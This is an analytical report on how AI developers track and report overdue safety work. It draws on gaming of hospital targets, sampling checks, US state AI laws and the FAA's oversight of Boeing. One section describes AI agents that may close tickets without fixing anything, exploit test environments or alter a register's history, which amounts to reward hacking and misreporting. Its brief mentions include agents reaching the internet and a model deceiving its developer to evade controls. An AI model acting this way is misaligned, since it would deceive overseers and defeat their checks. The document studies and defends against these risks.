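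A newer example came on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company delayed the new model instead of the safety work, which is the reverse of what happened to Phase 1.

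*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic now requires "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". If Anthropic had started training in November anyway, those protections would have been overdue from the first day. The decision to pause is good evidence that a company can put safety work first without a binding rule. But Anthropic hasn't published the standard as a dated goal with a test, so nobody outside can check in January whether the company has met it.

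### Other developers and the next dates

In March GovAI's researchers hoped that other developers would publish roadmaps. OpenAI's August plan has no dates, so comparing it with Anthropic's roadmap would make Anthropic look worse, because only Anthropic could visibly miss a date. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI publishes a comparable list with dates and a log of changes.

Anthropic's next target date is 15 December, for a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with deep access to a company's models and internal information. The proposal has to cover funding, access and independence. On 24 November the goal was still open and its date had not changed.

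The proposal is probably on track, because Anthropic wants it to draw on the company's own experience and already has some. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access. The team has since reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and published an estimate of how fast the company's models are improving. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

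It is harder to tell what Anthropic will accept as the finished proposal. It counted an existing framework towards the policymaker goal and could do the same with the essay, which Amodei describes as an early outline. Readers can check any document Anthropic names against the goal's three topics.

The 15 January deadline for the policy framework on the pace of AI development will be harder to miss, because Anthropic has promised either to publish a proposal or to explain why it decided not to, and a short note would be enough. The follow-up to the data-retention report offered the same kind of choice, and Anthropic met that deadline by announcing that it would not set a new goal. Allowing either outcome is a fair way to handle work whose value is uncertain, but meeting such a deadline shows only that the company reached a decision.

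The two goals due on 1 January are more important for safety. They would help Anthropic investigate attacks automatically and monitor its own AI development. As of 24 November, the log had no entry on either goal since February. With 38 days left, an outsider could not tell whether the goals were nearly finished or months behind, because Anthropic has published no intermediate dates for them.

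## How could the counts be manipulated, and what would catch it?

Anthropic published the new date for Phase 1 and the reason for it, so outsiders could still measure the project against its original date. A developer with a private register could move a date without telling anyone, and could lower its count of late safety work in several other ways without doing the work. Researchers who study targets call this gaming. Some gaming is lying, but much of it consists of decisions that each look reasonable on their own.

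### Nine ways to lower the count

The table pairs the figure that each method improves with a second figure that would expose the method.

| Method | Figure that improves | Second figure to watch | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an action unfinished | Closure rate | Share of sampled closures that fail a check | Evidence for closure, with the model version |
| Approve a deferral | Overdue count | Deferral rate | Approver, reason and new date |
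| Move the date before it passes | Overdue count | Original-date overdue count | Every past due date |
| Lower the severity | Overdue critical actions | Share of actions downgraded, and how close to the due date | First severity, and who changed it and when |
| Accept the finding or call it unfixable | Backlog | Number of acceptances, and how many are past their review date | Risk owner, measured risk, review date |
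| Merge several actions | Backlog and overdue count | Reports per action | The merged reports and their dates |
| Set distant dates | Closure rate | Median days allowed, by severity | Date of report and first due date |
| Stop looking | Backlog | Hours of testing, and results of a fixed set of attacks | Log of tests run |
| Never write the finding down | All of them | Share of warnings in other records that reached the register | Alerts, messages and outside reports |

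No single additional count catches every kind of manipulation. Suppose a manager has 20 overdue actions on the last day of a quarter. She marks 4 unfinished actions as complete and approves deferrals for 5. She lowers the severity of 3, which extends their time limit from 30 days to 90. She accepts the risk on another 3 and merges the last 5 into an action that isn't due until spring. The overdue count is now zero. A count based on original due dates would be 8, because it still includes the deferred and downgraded actions. Someone has to check the closures, the risk acceptances and the merger to find the other 12.

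Any deferral could be the right decision, so a high deferral rate is a reason to ask questions, not proof of manipulation. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the CSB's inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon blowout, discusses companies that let engineers deviate from a technical procedure with approval. He says many deviations mean either that the procedure is unsuitable or that people are avoiding it to save money or trouble. A high deferral rate at an AI developer could likewise mean either that the original dates were unrealistic or that people are avoiding the work. If the developer records a reason for each deferral, readers can at least see which explanation is more common.

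The timing of a downgrade matters too. A tester who lowers a finding's severity the day after filing it may have found that the attack rarely works. An owner who lowers it two days before the deadline has a more obvious motive, which is to keep the finding from becoming overdue, so someone else should approve the change.

Merging actions is often right, since one repair can resolve a hundred reports of the same gap. The simplest safeguard is a rule that gives the merged action the earliest due date and the highest severity of its parts. Under that rule, the manager in the example would still have had one overdue action, with the earliest due date of the five.

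A drop in testing is harder to spot, because on-time evaluations and a short backlog both look good. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, recommends reading the share of equipment tests done on schedule together with the share that the equipment failed. A plant can test late while all its equipment works, or test on time while many items fail. The equivalent for an AI developer is to read the share of evaluations done on time together with their findings and the hours testers spent. If testing hours and findings both fall by half, the drop in findings is not evidence that the model is safer.

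Two red teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses neither has found. Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses in a model, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the weaknesses the first team found. If it found half of all the model's weaknesses, the model has about 60, and the two teams together missed about 10. Both teams probably find the easy ones first, so the true number is likely to be higher.

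### Hospital targets in England

The best measurements of gaming come from health care, where governments published targets for lateness and researchers later compared the reported times with other evidence. From 2001 the English Department of Health published yearly ratings of public health organisations based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of organisations that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported successes with inspections, audits and patient surveys.

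Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. After it became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses declined fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but in the altered ones it jumped at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as meeting the target.

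The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied between services, from under 10% to over 50%. Bevan and Hood treat this mainly as a problem of definition, and some of the variation may have been innocent. But a service's score depended on how it classified calls, just as a developer's count of overdue critical actions depends on which actions it calls critical.

Hospitals had similar problems with waiting lists. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted theirs, three of them for about three years or more, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff made some of the adjustments by following incorrect procedures, while other adjustments looked deliberate. In five of the nine cases, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Auditors later made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19,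 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. A developer's register is likely to contain a similar mixture, in which most wrong entries are mistakes.

Patient surveys provided a check that did not depend on hospital records. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported stays that short. People misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 19 percentage points is hard to explain by memory errors alone.

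In the worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and as a result 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The true number was probably higher. A developer could similarly move engineers from uncounted work, such as monitoring, to actions about to become overdue. None of the second figures in the table would reveal this, because the actions would really have been closed.

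Bevan and Hood conclude that between 7% and 33% of organisations in the studies they cite had gamed their figures. They say nobody audited the data systematically, so they could not estimate how common gaming was overall or how much of the reported improvement was real.

### Replies to Bevan and Hood

At least some of the improvement was real. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared changes in waiting times in England and Scotland after their policies diverged. Scotland had the same kind of health service but no strong penalties for missing targets. Using both published and unpublished data, the paper estimated that the English regime cut the proportion of people on the list who had waited over six months by about 20%, and over a year by about 60%.

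Scotland also put some patients on a separate "deferred" list with no guaranteed waiting time, and by 2002 the Scottish government was worried about how long that list had grown. Partly because of such differences, Propper and colleagues used data that included information missing from the published figures. They could not test for side effects, though, so their result does not rule out that some hospitals gamed the targets.

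Researchers who looked for side effects of targets disagree about them. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour emergency target at all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 and found dramatic improvements and no evidence of the harmful effects others had predicted. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarises a study by Graham Cookson, who found that shorter waits worsened other measures of quality, such as readmissions. Both studies may be right, since they concern different targets.

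In 2009, New Zealand told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) used recorded times at four hospitals to measure how gaming developed. If times were recorded accurately, about 10% of stays between 360 and 369 minutes should be exactly 360 minutes. At one hospital in 2011, 24% were recorded as exactly 360.

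The researchers also measured the jump in the records of admitted patients just before the limit:

$$\text{spike} = a - \frac{b + c}{2}$$

The spike is the percentage of admitted patients whose stay ended in the last 15 minutes before the limit, minus the average of the percentages for the 15 minutes before and the 15 minutes after that period. If the three figures are 9%, 4% and 2%, the spike is 6 percentage points. Only one of the four hospitals had a visible spike in 2009, and it was small. By 2012 three had spikes of around 4 points, and the fourth had one of over 8.

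Some of these patients had really left the emergency department, but only for a short-stay unit next to it. Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming increased after the target had produced its real improvements, as hospitals opened or enlarged these units. They blamed the gaming on the lack of independent checks of recorded times, and thought that senior managers' strategies mattered more than the motives of individual staff. New Zealand had no financial penalties comparable to England's. The pressure came from published results and the health minister, so a developer can't rule out gaming just because nobody's pay depends on the count.

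A developer could apply the spike test to its repair times. With a 30-day limit, it would compare the share of closures on days 28 to 30 with the shares on days 25 to 27 and days 31 to 33. A spike alone proves little, because people legitimately hurry to meet deadlines. It would be more useful to test whether closures in the last three days fail an independent check more often than earlier ones. This needs a few hundred closures, so a register of 40 actions is too small.

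### Checking a random sample

Suppose 10% of a developer's closures are false and an independent person picks 30 of them at random to check. The probability that the sample includes at least one false closure is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

or about 96%, assuming the checker recognises a false closure when she sees one. If the false closures are rarer, she needs a much larger sample.

| False closures | Chance that 30 checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
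|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

If a checker finds nothing wrong in 30 closures, the register may still be inaccurate. The checker can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one closure in ten is false. If the checker finds three false closures among the 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

The most serious closures need separate checks. Suppose a developer closed 200 actions, 10 of them critical, and 2 of the critical closures are false. A random sample of 30 closures has a 72% chance of including neither. If the checker instead examines all 10 critical closures and picks the other 20 at random, she still checks 30 closures, and both false ones are among them.

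Staff should know that checks happen, but not which closures the checker will pick. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not whether a particular camera is working. A developer can publish its sampling method but draw the sample only after the quarter ends. If owners know in advance that the checker always looks at the ten largest repairs, they will take particular care over those ten.

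None of these checks can find a problem that nobody recorded, even if the checker examines every closure, because she draws her sample from the register. To find missing entries, she has to sample from other sources, for example by picking a total of 30 security alerts, outside researchers' reports and messages between engineers, and looking for each one in the register. If 10% of these warnings were never entered, she again has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. At OpenAI, such a check in June 2026 might have turned up the May observation of agents reaching the internet, if someone had mentioned it in writing.

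Someone may be willing to talk about problems that leave no written trace. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia get a useful tip from a member of staff on almost every visit. A developer could also run an anonymous survey asking employees whether they know of a safety problem missing from the register. Like the patient survey in England, it would give an imprecise number that managers couldn't adjust.

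Another approach is to create a problem and measure the response. Before the blowout, BP and Transocean ran unannounced tests, perhaps weekly, in which they simulated a sudden flow of gas or liquid into the well and timed how long crews took to respond. A developer could plant a harmless fault in a test environment and record whether anyone reports it and how long it takes to be assigned an owner. But practice isn't enough. On the night of the blowout, the crew took about 40 minutes to recognise a real flow, according to Hopkins.

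### Should bonuses depend on the counts?

BP's closure rate for process safety actions fell after the company took it out of the bonus formula, which suggests that pay affects how much late work gets done but doesn't show whether pay improves the work. Hopkins warns in his 2009 paper that once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to manage the measure instead of the danger. If a company rewards closing audit actions, managers can raise the figure by putting more people on the work or by accepting poorer work, and the second costs less.

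People can do a safety action badly and still close it without feeling dishonest. A manager who shortens a training course so that more people can take it hasn't falsified anything, and neither has an engineer who decides that a quick fix will do, but understating how often equipment fails requires lying. Hopkins therefore thinks companies should take "extreme care" before tying pay to counts of safety activity, and should respond to a bad figure by asking why. If a team is late because it has too few people, cutting its bonus will mostly lead to worse fixes.

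The case for tying managers' pay to the counts is that managers focus on what the company rewards. The Texas City refinery measured its leaks, but nobody's bonus depended on them, and they rose by half in two years. The injury rate counted for only a tenth of the bonus, but it fell to a third of the industry average. Hopkins thinks even a small bonus works partly as a sign of approval, especially after a review in which a superior praised the person for meeting the goal.

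The injury rate is an awkward example of success, though, because it excluded deaths. In 2004, BP paid the whole workforce extra for improving it, even though three people had died at the site that year. Hopkins also says companies commonly manipulate injury figures by discouraging reports or reclassifying injuries. The bonus clearly lowered the reported rate, and some of that fall may have come from fewer injuries.

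For *Do incentives work?* (2014), Maslen and Hopkins interviewed and observed managers at 11 oil, gas, petrochemical, pipeline and mining companies. They found that incentives influence managers' priorities, partly because people want approval and recognition as well as money. They conclude that a company that pays for financial results must also pay for preventing major accidents. The argument is persuasive for AI developers, where a manager who launches on time may earn far more than one who delays for an evaluation. But the study was about managers' motives, so it doesn't show that bonuses for preventing accidents reduce them.

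SHP (2022) reported that leaders and staff at companies in hazardous industries felt that linking safety results to pay did not improve safety and could harm it. They said the bonus didn't affect their decisions because it depended on the whole organisation having no incidents, which they had little control over. Companies could instead tie bonuses to closing safety actions, which people have more control over, but closures are also easier to fake.

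Hopkins suggests judging senior managers on specific things they control, not necessarily with numbers. A personnel manager can't do much about gas leaks, for example, but can make sure that safety-critical jobs are filled. At one company he studied, the chief executive set several objectives for each direct report, then rated the results on a scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all". An AI developer could rate a launch manager on whether evaluators had enough time and access, and a security manager on how reported weaknesses reached an owner. These ratings rely on the executive's judgement, so they work only if the executive wants to know how well the managers did.

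When pay depends on a count, a developer could limit the damage by counting only verified closures and measuring lateness from the first due date, which removes the reward for false closures and easy deferrals. It could also hold back part of a bonus for several years, an idea Hopkins and Maslen take from the finance industry, and cancel that part if a closed action turns out to be unfinished. They also point out that financial bonuses usually outweigh safety bonuses, often overwhelmingly for top leaders. A safety bonus of 5% would do little to restrain someone whose shares are worth many times their salary.

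### The cost to candour

People may report fewer problems if they know that outsiders will read the count. Suppose staff notice 100 problems a quarter and the company is late fixing 20% of the ones they record. If they record 90, the overdue count is 18. If the prospect of bad publicity makes them record only 50, the count is 10. This 44% drop makes the company look better, although it knows of 40 fewer problems.

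In 2000, St George's hospital in London drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work. Bevan and Hood worry that, under published targets, honest organisations like this one learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming as others do. This is a theory about how the mix of honest and gaming organisations changes, and the English data were too patchy to measure that change. But the reasoning applies directly to AI developers, because a company that publishes 40 overdue actions may face headlines while one that publishes nothing does not.

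Employees also have personal reasons not to report problems. BP's staff feared the consequences of reporting incidents, and members of OpenAI's safety team said their dismissals in 2026 had made colleagues afraid to speak. Letting anyone add a finding without a manager's permission would help a little, as would publishing new findings separately from overdue fixes.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because publication may itself help improve performance. England's waiting times fell under a regime that combined publication with the threat of dismissal, and Propper and colleagues could not tell what either would have achieved alone. Bevan and Hood's compromise is to be open about the process but publish the details only afterwards. For a developer, a delay of a few months would also give engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

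### When AI agents file and close the tickets

Developers increasingly have AI agents do routine software work, including opening, sorting and closing tickets in tracking systems. An agent might be better than a person at recording problems, because it has no career to protect and can file every alert at any hour. But OpenAI's staff had an alert in June 2026 and let the evaluation continue, so more alerts wouldn't have solved that problem. They could make it worse by burying important findings under hundreds of duplicates.

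Letting agents close tickets is riskier. If a developer trains an agent by rewarding it for each ticket it closes, the agent may learn to close tickets without fixing anything, a form of reward hacking. Anthropic found in 2026 that its models had exploited faults in several of its test environments, so this is plausible, but it is unclear how often agents do it with real safety tickets. The agent may also be handling findings about the model it runs on, or about that model's successor.

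Sampling closed tickets also works differently when agents close them. If a recurring error causes an agent to close 40% of its tickets wrongly, a sample of 30 will almost certainly reveal it. A rarer error is harder to catch, and it can do more damage than a person's error because the agent may repeat it across thousands of tickets before anyone checks.

Agents can also do the checking, which would let a developer check every closure instead of 30. The checks will catch fewer false closures if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent that closed the ticket. If 10% of closures are false, an independent checker that misses one in five of them leaves 2% of all closures false and undetected. A checker built on the same model as the agent might miss four in five, which leaves 8%.

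It is hard to tell how good a checker is by sampling its results. If 100 of 1,000 closures are false and the checker finds 80 of them, 20 are left among the remaining 920. A random sample of 30 from those 920 has only about an even chance of including a false one. The developer would learn more by adding 50 known false closures to the checker's work and counting how many it catches.

An agent that can edit the register may be able to change its history too, including first due dates and severities. The original-date overdue count and the share of actions downgraded both depend on that history. A developer should keep the log of changes in a separate system that agents can add to but not alter, and record whether a person or an agent made each change. The same restriction should apply to managers, since the hospitals in England and New Zealand altered their records without using AI.

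## Who should see the counts, and what should a high count trigger?

Even a tamper-evident register is useless unless someone with the power to act reads it. An AI developer's counts could go to its managers and board, outside evaluators under contract, regulators, or the public. These readers can respond to a high count in different ways, and some could use detailed counts to do harm.

### Why API publishes only two of its four tiers

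The fourth edition of the American Petroleum Institute (API) standard on process safety indicators replaced the 2021 edition in August 2026 and keeps its four tiers. API (2026) considers Tiers 1 and 2, which count releases, suitable for public reporting. It intends Tiers 3 and 4, which include late repairs and inspections, for internal use because they are "unique at individual facilities".

After Texas City, the CSB called for both leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting, as well as indicators for individual facilities. Keim (2012) quoted this recommendation in *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention* when testifying for API. The two published tiers are leading indicators only in the sense that a small release may warn of a large one. But after reviewing the third edition, the CSB accepted that the standard identifies both leading and lagging indicators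 for public reporting.

API's argument about comparison is a weak reason for AI developers to withhold the number. Their closure rates would be hard to compare too, since each developer could treat deferrals differently, but a reader who follows one developer for two years can learn whether it is getting better or worse if the formula stays the same.

AI developers have a better reason for secrecy because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. A stranger who learns that a refinery is late inspecting a vessel usually can't get near it, but one who learns which wording gets past a model's filter for weapons questions can use it the same day. Individual findings should therefore stay private at least until engineers have fixed them.

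Counts are much safer to publish than findings. Attackers who read "four critical findings open, the oldest for 84 days" learn only that there is something to find, which they probably assume already. A finer breakdown is more dangerous, because "one critical finding open in the filter for biological questions" would show attackers where to look. A developer could break its counts down by severity but not by system, and publish them a quarter late, when it should have fixed most of the weaknesses.

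### What the laws let each reader see

Three US states have passed similar laws for the largest AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect in 2028.

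| Reader | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and board | Safety staff's warnings about catastrophic danger, at least quarterly | The full report of a yearly independent audit |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing by right | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Regulators | Summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; the audit report with redactions |
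| The public | The safety framework; a report with each new model | The same, plus a summary of the audit and the redacted report |

New York's entries would look much like California's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the Illinois audit the most significant departure from the other two laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the state laws are becoming a national standard in practice.

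California's law doesn't require developers to keep a record of open or late safety actions, or to show one to anyone. Neither do the Illinois provisions on frameworks, audits and incidents, and New York's law probably doesn't either, since it closely resembles California's. In Europe, companies that follow the EU Code of Practice send the European Commission's AI Office regular reports on their models' risks. These reports may mention unfinished work, but they aren't dated lists of tasks. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives nobody a right to a developer's records.

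California's law comes closest to a register in its rules on employee warnings. A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the warnings and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a warning with anyone accused in it. A board that reads these reports will see some problems that have been open for months. But the law sets no deadline for resolving them, and these rules don't cover ordinary red-team findings.

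Enforcement could also reveal late safeguards. In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can pursue. If the framework says a safeguard must be in place before release and it isn't, the developer has broken the law. This gives firm promises some force, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague ones, because a promise to repair critical findings "within seven days" risks a penalty every time a repair takes eight, while a promise to repair them "promptly" carries much less risk.

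California and Illinois both forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published a 98% closure rate while knowing that a tenth of the closures were false would probably be breaking these laws. The laws therefore give readers some reason to believe a published count, but they also give the developer's lawyers some reason to advise against publishing one.

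### What each reader needs

Managers need the whole list, with names, because they assign the people who do the work. A board can't read hundreds of entries, so it should get every critical one, along with the deferral rate and the longest delay. It should get these figures separately for each part of the company, because averages like the ones BP's executives received can hide one bad refinery.

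Outside evaluators can test whether the register is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see governance records and interview staff as well as test models. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a redacted or summarised version. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out significant deception. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet, so an auditor today has to take some of the register on trust.

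The Illinois audit, which Wilson Sonsini describes as the first such requirement in the US, could cover overdue work indirectly. The auditor must report material deviations from the law's requirements, which include following the framework, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. An auditor could reasonably ask how the company tracks unfinished safety work and request the register. If no register exists, the auditor can recommend one, but the audit provision doesn't require the developer to create it.

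The act also partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and could pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent developers from choosing auditors for leniency, as well as other ways of paying auditors.

A yearly visit also misses a lot if the auditor looks only at what is overdue that day. The auditor has an 8% chance of seeing an action that was overdue for 30 days during the year, and a 23% chance of seeing one that was overdue for 84 days. Asking for the register's full history solves this, provided nobody has altered it. Embedded evaluators, such as the METR team with employee-like access at Anthropic, can see an action become overdue while there is still time to act. They may also hear about problems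 that nobody wrote down. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to embarrass them.

Regulators get less than one might expect. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General may ask to see the audit report, but only with the developer's redactions. The act does exempt any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected them to receive some. Developers must report four kinds of incident. Three involve physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would be reportable only if the agents' behaviour fitted the fourth kind, which is debatable.

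The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use would be a natural place for the counts. A developer could add a page listing the number of open critical actions, their ages, and how many it had deferred. California and Illinois already exempt these summaries from public-records requests and restrict which officials can read them, so attackers couldn't get the page through a records request. Regulators should probably not collect the findings behind the counts, because a government file of several developers' unfixed weaknesses would be worth stealing. Inspectors could instead read the details at the developer's office. Illinois lets developers require this of auditors.

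The public can't check individual repairs, but it can notice when a developer breaks a promise. The laws make late reports easier to spot. British lawmakers had asked Google to define deployment and publish its safety reports on a set timeline, and California's law does both for large developers. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, and requires a summary of the model's risk assessments by then. A developer could still argue that an "experimental" release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts.

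### How the US aviation regulator limited Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX shortly after departure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar aircraft and capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. It also gave the company 90 days to write a plan for repairing its quality system.

The FAA also told Boeing to choose indicators of the system's health. Whitaker (2024), as head of the FAA, told Congress in *Implementation of Boeing’s Comprehensive Action Plan* that these had specific control limits that would trigger corrective action. Runway Girl Network (2025) reported that Boeing had six main indicators, including one for the amount of rework needed on undelivered aircraft, and that the FAA was using them to decide whether a higher production rate was justified.

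Aircraft makers call their version of overdue work "traveled work" because an unfinished task travels down the production line with the aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Weighs Boeing Production Cap Decision* reports that Bedford, a later head of the FAA, named it as a remaining problem after visiting Boeing's factory in August 2025, while the decision on Boeing's production cap was pending.

The FAA capped production because of an accident, though, not because of a high count of late work. The counts mattered only when Boeing wanted the cap raised, and even then no count was decisive. The Irish Times (2024) reported Whitaker as saying that no numerical targets were tied to lifting the cap, and the FAA's *Press Conference on Boeing’s Roadmap for Continuous Improvement* gave the condition as "until we're satisfied".

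The FAA checked Boeing's work repeatedly before letting it build more aircraft. FAA (2024) describes weekly meetings with Boeing about its measures, monthly reviews, extra inspectors in the factories and conversations with employees. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA allowed 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, when Boeing cited performance goals it had set with the regulator. The FAA approved 47 a month in May 2026, after Boeing had tested its system at that rate and FAA inspectors had reviewed the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 line.

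This approach has two advantages over a fixed threshold. Boeing couldn't win approval just by relabelling late tasks, because inspectors were looking at the aircraft as well as the figures. The cap also limited growth without closing the factory, so the FAA could keep it in place for 21 months at a cost the company could bear. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell why the FAA was satisfied in October 2025 and not six months earlier, or whether commercial pressure influenced the decision.

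An AI developer could limit growth in the same way by holding a model at its current number of users or internal agents until it has dealt with its old critical findings. A regulator would find this harder to impose. The FAA could withhold the certificate that each new 737 MAX needed to fly, and it issued those certificates itself for more than six years. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty after a violation, but the law doesn't mention holding back a release. From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model there unless they have paid a fee and filed a disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the company's names, addresses and owners.

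### A limit on the total or a rule for critical actions

A developer could refuse to start a training run or release a model while its total of open safety actions is above some limit. Or it could ignore the total and refuse while any critical action is open. The table applies both rules, with an example limit of eight, to the 10 actions left open in the example register, of which 3 were critical, and to another developer whose automated testers have found many minor problems.

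| Situation | Open actions | Critical | Limit of eight | No critical action open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example register | 10 | 3 | Stop | Stop |
| The same register after two minor repairs | 8 | 3 | Start | Stop |
| Another developer, with automated testers | 60 | 0 | Stop | Start |

The limit on the total gives the wrong answer in the last two rows. It lets a manager start with three critical weaknesses still open after finishing two easy jobs, and it makes a developer more likely to be stopped if it looks hard for weaknesses. A high total is still worth a review, though not an automatic stop, because it may mean that engineers can't keep up, as with Anthropic's training environments in spring 2026.

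Plants have a rule closer to the critical-action one. OSHA's process safety regulation requires a review before a new or significantly modified unit takes in hazardous chemicals. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, procedures are in place and staff are trained. For a new unit, the plant must also have resolved the recommendations from its hazard analysis. The review covers only what the unit needs before it starts, and sets no limit on the plant's backlog.

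The rule is hard to follow if testers keep finding critical weaknesses. If they find $\lambda$ a month at random times, and each stays open for $T$ months on average, the chance that none is open on a given day is

$$P(\text{none open}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If a developer has four findings a month and takes two weeks to repair each one, about two are open on average, and the chance that none are open on a given day is about 14%. The developer would be blocked on most days, and the easiest way to reach a day with no open findings would be to stop testing for a few weeks before the launch.

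A more workable rule would block the start only if a critical action has neither a finished repair nor a tested interim protection. Engineers may need two weeks to repair a weakness but only a day to switch off the feature that exposes it, much like lowering the pressure in a vessel that is waiting for a weld. With one day of exposure per finding, the chance of a clear day rises to 88%. An executive should sign for each interim protection, with an expiry date, or the exceptions will pile up as deferrals do at a plant.

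Managers can also ignore a clear start rule, as BP's did at Texas City when they restarted the tower with a faulty pressure control valve. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date needs the authority to block a launch, and the public frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues studied don't name anyone with that authority.

Unlike a release, a training run lasts for weeks or months, and the model may become more dangerous during that time, so checking the register only at the start would miss anything testers find later. California's law requires frameworks to describe how developers review risks when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't mention the decision to begin or continue training. A developer could set its own hold points, for example each time it saves a version of the model for testing, and apply the critical-action rule at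 each one.

OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would require a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The register would supply part of the evidence. Each open critical finding is a possible gap in the argument, so the developer would have to explain why training can safely continue despite it. Unlike a count, this takes into account how much each finding matters at that stage. A flaw in the isolation of the training environment may matter a great deal, while one in a public chat filter hardly matters until customers can reach the model. However, a good writer can explain away almost any open item, so the safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it.

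### Would a hard stop make people hide problems?

The main objection to any hard stop is that it gives people a reason to leave findings out of the register. If one critical entry can delay a launch by six weeks, an engineer who notices a problem on the Friday before launch must either leave it out or disappoint her colleagues.

The objection is serious because a count can't include work that was never recorded. No paperwork existed for the work on the panel that blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft, and Whitaker told a Senate hearing that, as he understood it, Boeing didn't know who had done it, FlightGlobal reported. That job could not have appeared in any count of late work. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) also found that Boeing was still failing to document defective parts properly months after the accident, and that some of its employees could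 inspect their own work. Neither problem shows that the cap caused anyone to hide anything, since the paperwork was missing before the cap was imposed.

The strength of this objection depends on how many reports a hard stop discourages. Suppose testers notice ten critical weaknesses before a launch. Under a hard stop they record only seven, engineers repair all seven, and the model launches with three weaknesses that managers don't know about. Under a softer rule they record all ten, engineers repair eight, and the model launches with two known weaknesses, both covered by interim protections. The softer rule is better here. But if the hard stop discouraged only one report, the model would launch with one hidden weakness instead of two known ones, and the choice would be much closer. Nobody has measured how many reports a stop rule suppresses at an AI developer.

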